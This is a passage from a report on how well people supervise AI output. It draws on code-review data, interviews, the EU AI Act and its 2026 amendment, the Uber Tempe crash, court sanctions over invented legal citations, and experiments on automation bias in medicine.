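This was a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on spending for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI, where the drop in review coverage was much smaller. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024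 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the rest. Longer code would lower this measure even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. The decline on both kinds of change suggests either that reviewers were stretched generally or that some AI use went undetected.

### Why a stable revert rate does not show that review worked

At the company, He and colleagues found that reverts, which undo merged code, fell slightly as a share of changes. One might expect that share to rise if reviewers had started missing many more defects. Authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change.

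This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence about how well people review, because a revert happens only if a defect gets through review, someone notices it, and that person undoes the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate can stay level while review gets worse, as an invented example shows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
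| Changes with a defect | 50 | 90 |
| Defective changes stopped in review | 30 | 30 |
| Defective changes merged | 20 | 60 |
| Defective changes later reverted | 10 | 30 |
| Reverts as a share of merged changes | about 1% | about 1% |

The reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 33%, and three times as many defects have reached the product. The revert rate has not changed, because the AI makes fewer errors per change and the rate is calculated over more changes. A stable revert rate is equally consistent with a better outcome, in which automated reviewers catch everything that people used to catch.

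The share of proposed changes that developers merged also stayed roughly level, but this measure is even less informative, because it rises when reviewers approve more readily, whatever the quality of the changes. To find out whether review worked, the company would have needed to plant errors for reviewers to catch, or to thoroughly review a random sample of merged changes a second time.

### Using AI to check AI

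The company responded to its shortage of reviewers mainly by automating review, and late in the study it began accepting some changes with only AI review and automatic approval. Individuals also use AI to check code. Nine of the 20 interviewees in Bangladesh cross-checked code with another AI tool. One of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues gives two agents the same prompt and is more confident when they agree. He also asks an agent to diagram how data moves through a large change, to check whether the main parts connect properly.

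The diagram helps a supervisor check the work, but agreement between two agents may lead the supervisor to skip checking. The value of that agreement depends on whether the two agents make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of defects and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of defects get past both. If they miss the same defects, 20% still get through, and the supervisor is now more confident in the flawed work. Two agents that receive the same ambiguous prompt could easily misread it in the same way.

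Nobody measured how many defects the company's automated reviewers caught. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, a supervisor who believes they are approving every output may be approving only some of them.

### What junior developers say they leave to AI

Experienced developers can at least compare an agent's code with code they have written. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil who had been in their jobs for between four months and about two years. Whether they used AI depended mainly on whether they could check the result, rather than on the deadline or the complexity of the task. They used it for page layouts, routine database operations and tests, and avoided using it for architecture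 and business rules.

Two cases show what happened when they broke this rule. An intern used AI to connect an application to Google Maps without knowing the subject. He asked a colleague to review the result but still felt uneasy. A junior developer on a financial project let AI write a business rule he did not fully understand. The client noticed the error, and the team had to reverse the affected operations.

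The rule is almost the opposite of the experienced developers' fourth shortcut, to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. Juniors may be more cautious because they feel less secure, but they may also have described what they think they should do rather than what they do. Bastos and Ribeiro found a similar gap elsewhere in the interviews. Nearly all the participants said that AI creates dependence, and nearly all denied being dependent themselves. The sample came largely from one researcher's contacts, so it is weak evidence of how common either attitude is.

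The juniors' conversations with senior colleagues had changed too. Most now asked AI how to write something, and asked their seniors whether what they had produced followed the company's rules or fitted the design of the system. These are questions a supervisor asks, and the answers could teach juniors a good deal about judging code. But the juniors also thought they were learning less deeply. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the "formative paradox": employers increasingly want people who can judge code, while AI takes over the writing through which people used to learn to judge it. The interviews show that juniors worry about learning less deeply, but finding out whether they do would take controlled tests of people learning to program with AI.

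### Checking outside software

Doctors who use AI to write up consultations have a comparable task. The software listens to the visit and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system about their edits.

Some edits corrected serious errors. One draft gave a patient the transplant history of their spouse, who was also in the room. Others turned a possible diagnosis into a firm one, or left out symptoms the patient had denied having, which help to rule out diseases. But correcting factual errors was the least common of the four main reasons for editing. Seventeen clinicians mentioned it, while 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 wanted the note to be more professional or quicker to read. Supervisors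 may therefore spend much of their time making acceptable output usable, which leaves less time for finding errors.

Clinicians have an advantage over the developers because they were at the visit and can compare the draft with their memory of it. Whoever receives the finished document can't do that. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the drugs the patient had started, but not why doctors had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers, or whether the patient had had a seizure. It was well written, and only a reader who knew what to expect would have noticed what was missing.

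The clinicians quoted in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* said AI had moved their effort from writing to checking. People at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria gave similar accounts in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026). A sales and marketing lead, for example, still had to find sources to defend what the AI had written.

People can also check AI's work less thoroughly without anything going visibly wrong. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 staff at a hospital group where AI had begun to propose radiation doses for cancer patients. One specialist in planning doses used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand. With the AI's plan in front of her, she often stopped after one or two. Planning became 15% faster and the plans stayed within acceptable limits, so the change was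 not visible in the hospital's own figures. Samir Passi worked on both this study and the interviews with 17 developers, so the two studies' similar conclusions are not entirely independent.

### The skills these accounts reveal

**Specifying** means working out what the AI will not know unless someone says it. One developer described asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds exactly that, whereas a programmer would realise that the user also needs to set how long the stop lasts. When a patient points to a rash, some clinicians now say aloud that it is on the right arm, because the software cannot see the gesture.

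Breaking a job into parts makes the work easier to check. A developer might ask for one function with a known input and an expected result, instead of a whole feature. If the function fails, the developer has few places to look for the error. But the developer has to know where to divide the system so that each part can be tested separately, and someone still has to check that the parts work together.

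**Choosing what to inspect** matters when there is too much to read. One developer looks over the whole change, then goes to the most important parts first. A senior cancer doctor ignores the AI's plan when a patient's anatomy is unusual. Ehsan and colleagues found that veterans seemed to know when to distrust the system, while less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even in complex cases. This was an impression from observation and interviews, not a measured difference in errors.

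**Knowing when to stop** includes stopping the agent, discarding its work and deciding not to use an agent at all. One of the developers in Bangladesh asked for a simple function and received a much larger structure with unnecessary file operations. He threw it away and wrote the function himself. Another respondent's team spent two days debugging an AI-generated module before rewriting it from scratch. To stop sooner, the team would have needed to estimate well how long the rewrite would take, which is hard for anyone who has never written such a module.

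## What laws, court cases and accident reports show

Most of the developers and clinicians described above decided for themselves how closely to check an AI system's work. For some uses of AI, European law will soon require employers to appoint competent supervisors, but it does not say how to establish that a supervisor is competent. Accident reports and court rulings describe failed supervision in more detail than interviews can. In the two cases below, the supervisors probably knew enough to prevent the failure.

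### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them at work. The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, marks exams or is a safety component of a medical device. A company cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Coding agents and tools that draft contracts are not normally high-risk, so the Act's oversight duties won't apply to much of the work described so far.

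Article 14 is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Providers have to make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate", but Article 14 does not require supervisors to achieve a set result. A supervisor who knows about automation bias from reading a warning may still approve a wrong output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

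Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The rest of the article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. It also leaves them free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could give the job to a senior radiologist or to a trainee, if that person is competent.

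### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 14 and 26(2) without changing their wording, and it weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

| Duty | Who has it | Change in July 2026 | When it applies |
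|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Weakened | Since 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14: design for oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 26(2): competent supervisors | Deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed | Same dates as Article 14 |

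The original dates for high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The European Commission's *Article 14* labels amended passages, but none of the oversight rules has a label. Article 26(2) also has the same wording in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a copy from before the amendment.

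The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts high-risk systems from these duties if they are already on the market or in use by the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. A company that installs applicant-ranking software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to appoint a competent supervisor under Article 26(2). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

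The rules for products are also looser. The Commission may limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Under the amendment, neither article applies directly to machinery, as was already the case for motor vehicles.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require organisations to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU legislators gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. Supervisors of high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26(2) requires.

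### What the Act leaves undefined

The Act does not define the "necessary competence" of a supervisor. It sets no exam, minimum experience or catch rate, and does not specify whether a supervisor needs domain knowledge, knowledge of AI, or both. A non-binding introductory passage in the original Act mentions AI literacy as part of competence. But in the programming experiment described earlier, finding the hidden defects was associated with skill in the programming language, not with familiarity with AI agents. Article 14 implies some domain knowledge, because a supervisor who cannot read a scan can hardly interpret an AI system's diagnosis of it.

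Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that organisations do not need to issue certificates and mentions internal records of training. The Commission's advice concerned the old Article 4, and Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) notes that Article 26 imposes a separate duty to train those who oversee high-risk systems. Employers may still be tempted to use the same records to prove competence under both articles, but a record that a supervisor attended a course would not show that the supervisor can find an error.

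"Authority" and "support" are just as open to interpretation. It is unclear from the Act, for example, whether the hurried graders in the workshops described earlier had the necessary support. The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. These could settle such questions, but the amendment sets no deadline for them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from video, vehicle data and phone records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

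The operator had to watch the road and the system, hold both hands just above the wheel and one foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Uber's design relied heavily on the operator taking over. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. When Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17.

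| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
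| About 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The operator told investigators that the phone was in a bag and the tablet was the distraction, but records from both devices contradicted this. Researchers who interview people about supervising AI can rarely check their answers against such records.

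Lack of training does not explain the failure. The operator had completed a three-week course that included classroom teaching, written and driving tests, and practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. Uber prepared its operators for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as the victim did. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself and had received an award for good performance. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge of the system as factors. An employer with similar records could make a good case that its supervisor had the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires.

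Uber failed mainly in staffing and monitoring. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have spotted the pedestrian, or by being there might have discouraged the operator from watching television.

A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. They identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The phone rule was in a general policy booklet, and staff did not have to sign it separately. Uber later expanded its training on distraction, although the NTSB had not listed poor training as a cause.

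The operator could take over when prompted. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The warning just before the crash came too late to be useful, so the operator would have had to notice the danger without help. A test of how quickly supervisors respond to alarms would not have shown whether the operator could do that.

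When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car, installed a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, limited the speed to 25 miles per hour and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes addressed the failures that the NTSB identified, but because Uber introduced them together, it would be hard to tell from later results how much the supervision itself had improved.

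### Lawyers and invented citations

Since 2023, courts have repeatedly sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama sanctioned senior lawyers as well as the person who drafted the motions. A partner reviewing the drafts had used ChatGPT to find supporting citations and added them without checking. Neither the person who drafted the motions nor the head of their practice group, whose name was also on the filings, checked the additions.

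The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, although only one had used ChatGPT. She relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. She did not sanction the firm because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct.

In this case the reviewer introduced the error and the drafter relied on the reviewer, whereas people usually expect a junior to make the mistake and a senior to miss it. A firm that requires two people to see every document could fail in the same way if each assumes the other has checked the citations. Someone has to be responsible for looking them up after the last change.

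The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) explains how existing professional rules apply to generative AI. It is advisory, and each state has its own binding rules, usually based on the association's model. Under Model Rule 5.1, a lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows the professional rules. Rule 5.3 sets a similar duty for lawyers who supervise assistants who are not lawyers. The opinion adds that managers should set clear policies on AI and firms should train the people who use AI.

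A supervisor can break Rule 5.1 by failing to make reasonable efforts, even without knowing about the invented citation. The supervisor is generally responsible for the other lawyer's own violation only if the supervisor ordered or approved the conduct, or knew about it in time to prevent the harm and did nothing. Juniors also have duties. Under Rule 5.2, they may follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, but whether a cited case exists is not arguable.

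*Formal Opinion 512* requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their AI tool can and cannot do, but not to become experts in AI. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarise many long contracts might not have to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. This tests the tool, but the opinion has no comparable test of whether the lawyer can recognise a bad summary, so it leaves much the same gap as the AI Act.

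### Why failures cannot give a catch rate

Accident reports and court rulings can explain how a failure happened, sometimes second by second, but not how often supervision fails, because investigators and courts mostly see the cases in which something went wrong. For instance, a court's records would contain 20 filings with invented citations whether supervisors had caught 5 out of 25 such filings (20%) or 1,980 out of 2,000 (99%).

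The Tempe evidence has the same problem. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving self-driving Uber test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, but the list cannot show how many others the operators prevented. Managers also reviewed so little of the video that the 18 known violations of the phone rule cannot show how common phone use was.

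Failures that come to light are often the easiest to prove. An opposing lawyer can search for a cited case and find that it does not exist, and camera footage can show that an operator was looking at a phone. It is much harder to show that a lawyer accepted a weak argument because the AI expressed it well. A client may lose without anyone tracing the loss to the AI's draft, and in that case no court will sanction the supervisor. Court records therefore probably overstate the share of failures that come from skipping a simple check.

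The two cases provide little evidence about whether supervisors need tacit knowledge, because the operator could have looked at the road and any of the lawyers could have looked up the citations.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depended on people being able to correct the algorithm, and Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot do this reliably.

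If he is right, the requirement provides little protection but makes a flawed system easier to justify. An agency can answer concerns about errors by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When the system causes harm, that official may take the blame, while the managers who bought it and the company that built it avoid responsibility.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits part of this argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator was watching television, so the blame was not simply for failing at an impossible job. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing causes. It also observed that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which makes it hard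 to defend Uber's decision to rely on one person without checking their attention.

Green's claim about human ability does not apply to every kind of supervision. Advanced programmers did better than beginners in the programming experiment, which suggests that who does the checking can matter, but even the advanced group missed many defects. Green's objection is strongest when an organisation appoints a supervisor without knowing whether that person, or anyone else, can do the job in the time available.

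### Requiring evidence of ability

The law could require organisations to show that their supervisors can do the job. Green's proposal would partly do this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the system. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the official who will later have to catch the algorithm's errors.

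A regulator could also require tests of individual supervisors. Aviation regulators already require airline pilots to show regularly, usually in a simulator, that they can handle failures. For an AI system that ranks job applicants, the test might use past applications with errors added on purpose, such as a qualified candidate wrongly rejected. It would also need to include correct rankings, to measure how often supervisors flag them as errors.

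The test would have to be long enough to separate good supervisors from lucky ones. In an invented example, a regulator requires supervisors to catch at least 70% of the seeded errors, and two candidates have true catch rates of 60% and 80%.

| Seeded errors in the test | Catches needed | Chance that the 60% supervisor passes | Chance that the 80% supervisor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 38% | 88% |
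| 40 | 28 | 13% | 96% |

A test with 10 errors would pass more than a third of supervisors like the weaker candidate. A test with 40 errors is much better, but someone has to prepare the errors and confirm that the remaining outputs are correct. Small employers would find this expensive, and legislators relaxed the AI literacy duty partly to spare them. Regulators could reduce the cost by providing shared tests for common uses, though they would have to keep the answers secret and update the tests as the systems changed.

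Passing a test would not guarantee good supervision on the job. The operator in Tempe had passed driving and knowledge tests but stopped watching the road when nobody was checking. An organisation would also need to monitor its supervisors at work, for example by occasionally planting errors for them to catch. If they could not reach the required catch rate even with enough time and training, the organisation would have to change the system or stop using it. This rule would answer much of Green's objection, because an organisation could no longer justify a flawed system simply by appointing someone to watch it.

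## Experiments on catching AI errors

Because experimenters choose the AI errors themselves, they can measure what share people catch, which accident reports and court rulings don't reveal. They show people a series of AI outputs, some wrong, and compare each person's answer with the correct one. Most of these experiments are in medicine. Several compare experienced clinicians with trainees, and these comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether people who know the work are better at rejecting wrong advice.

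### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, a screen showed a suggested rating and a heatmap of the areas that had supposedly been important to the AI's rating. In fact there was no AI, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct so that participants would come to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

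| Group | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. When the AI's suggestions were correct, the groups did about equally well, so a manager who saw only those results could not have told a beginner from a veteran. When the suggestions were wrong, the beginners rated two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly. The veterans rated five or six correctly, so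 experience helped a good deal, but they still got more than half wrong.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram they rated, so the 80% figures do not measure their unaided performance, and it is unknown how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. The catch rate may also have been higher than the one in the table, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong rating but then chose a different wrong one got no credit.

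The errors were also far more common than they would be in a clinic, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

### Comparing people with and without the AI

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, did measure unaided performance. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants had to decide whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses from an invented AI system that was wrong about three of them. The results for those three were:

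| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors did best with wrong advice, but they had also done best without it. The wrong advice lowered their scores by as many points as it lowered the students' scores. Their relative loss was smaller, at about a third of their correct answers compared with about half for the students. Hedman and colleagues, using another measure, conclude that the AI misled less experienced participants more often. By any of these measures, much of the experienced doctors' advantage came from already knowing more about eardrums.

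These three photographs were also unusually hard. Without AI, participants diagnosed 41% of them correctly, compared with 67% of the others. With AI, the figures were 25% and 83%. So 26 points of the 58-point gap between cases with right and wrong advice existed without any advice. If the 12 mammograms in the earlier experiment were also harder than average, the wrong suggestions caused less of the drop than the table implies.

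In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones with a real AI system. The system had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the study's 21 sets of arm and hand X-rays. Each participant looked at three sets before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. Students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (33% of the time, against 19% for qualified radiographers).

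The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. Over 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, which may explain why even the qualified radiographers did poorly. Still, accuracy across all participants rose from 52% to 61% with an AI that was right only 57% of the time. Bad advice makes individual decisions worse, but people can still gain overall from a mediocre system if it corrects more of their mistakes than it causes.

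### Experiments where training made a large difference

Experience mattered most in a study of radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half the estimates were wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging placement.

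The early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimates were correct, but in only 45.3% when they were wrong. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The difference was largest for cancers that the AI rated too low, where the early residents' accuracy dropped from 92% to 48%, while the advanced residents scored 96%.

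The early residents did lose some confidence in the AI's estimate when it was wrong. Their median confidence fell from 4 out of 5 to 3, whereas the advanced residents' fell from 5 to 1. Across both groups, when residents had put a case in the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the AI's wrong advice about what to do next 19% of the time. In those cases they failed at intervention rather than detection, because they had assessed the case correctly but did not act on their assessment.

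*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for false alarms. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The groups were so small that a few individuals could account for the result.

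A study of autism referrals suggests an even larger gap, but the result rests on only ten decisions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, had 21 clinicians read children's records, half of them with an AI tool that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision none of four times (0%), and fully trained clinicians did so four of six times (67%). One more correct decision by a trainee would have raised the trainees' rate to 25%.

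In that study, the researchers mistakenly left a sentence in one child's record stating that the child had autism. The AI suggested otherwise, and only two of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the same record without the AI.

### Experiments where it made little difference

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) watched videos of patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They judged whether each patient had cancer or its early signs. A real AI system marked suspicious areas.

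The researchers found no significant difference between experts and non-experts in how often wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Non-experts abandoned 15 of 52 such judgements (29%) and experts abandoned 5 of 18 (28%). Only four participants were experts, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 38 doctors treated a mannequin with sepsis in a mock intensive care ward. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw what an AI supposedly recommended. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, with no significant difference between senior and junior doctors.

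This catch rate is much higher than one would expect from the mammogram results. Festor and colleagues defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose, which is easier to spot than a mammogram rated one category too high. The doctors also chose their own doses before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them.

The juniors made up for what they lacked by asking for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. When the researchers counted these requests as catches, juniors caught 94% of the dangerous recommendations and seniors caught 91%. A junior doctor can therefore supervise AI safely when someone more experienced is available to ask. But a hospital that relied on this would need enough seniors to answer the requests, which would take up a lot of their time.

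The experiments differ too much for a meaningful average, so the table shows their results side by side. For studies with more than two groups, it includes only the least and most experienced.

| Study | People | Wrong outputs | What the percentages compare | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms | 27 | 12 of 40 | Accuracy with right and wrong advice | 80% to 20% | 82% to 46% |
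| Hedman and colleagues: eardrums | 259 | 3 of 21 | Accuracy without AI and with wrong advice | 35% to 17% | 56% to 36% |
| Rainey and colleagues: X-rays | 94 | 9 of 21 | Accuracy without AI and with wrong advice | 59% to 49% | 69% to 64% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: written breast cases | 20 | About half | Accuracy with right and wrong advice | 77% to 45% | 91% to 89% |
| Leroy and colleagues: autism referrals | 21 | 2 of 8 | Accuracy with right and wrong advice | 69% to 0% | 56% to 67% |
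| Roser and colleagues: Barrett's oesophagus | 22 | About 15% | Correct judgements kept after wrong advice | 71% | 72% |
| Festor and colleagues: intensive care | 38 | 2 of 6 | Dangerous advice stopped or referred to a senior | 94% | 91% |

In most rows, the more experienced group did better than the less experienced one when the advice was wrong, and in none did it do clearly worse. But wrong advice usually still affected the experienced groups. Among groups that made a reasonable number of decisions, only the advanced residents' performance hardly changed, and they were reading written descriptions rather than scans.

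### Doctors trained to use AI

Knowing about AI might add to the partial protection that comes from knowing the work. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

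Doctors given error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice was faulty in three of six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they were right on only about 62% of the faulty ones. Participants did not have to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training did not prevent automation bias. It cannot show whether the training reduced it, because every participant had taken the course. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a different remedy on 72 doctors with similar training.) General warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research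 on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. This is discouraging for the EU AI Act, which relies partly on making supervisors aware of automation bias.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, so the effect may have little to do with machines. In that case, supervisors need to be able to stick to a sound judgement when any credible source disagrees, and a course about language models would not necessarily teach that.

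### Breast screening with a real AI

Experiments with planted errors measure the harm that wrong advice does, but an AI system that is usually right also prevents mistakes. The best evidence on the balance between the two comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software helped radiologists detect cancers. It also assigned each mammogram to either one or two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

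| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

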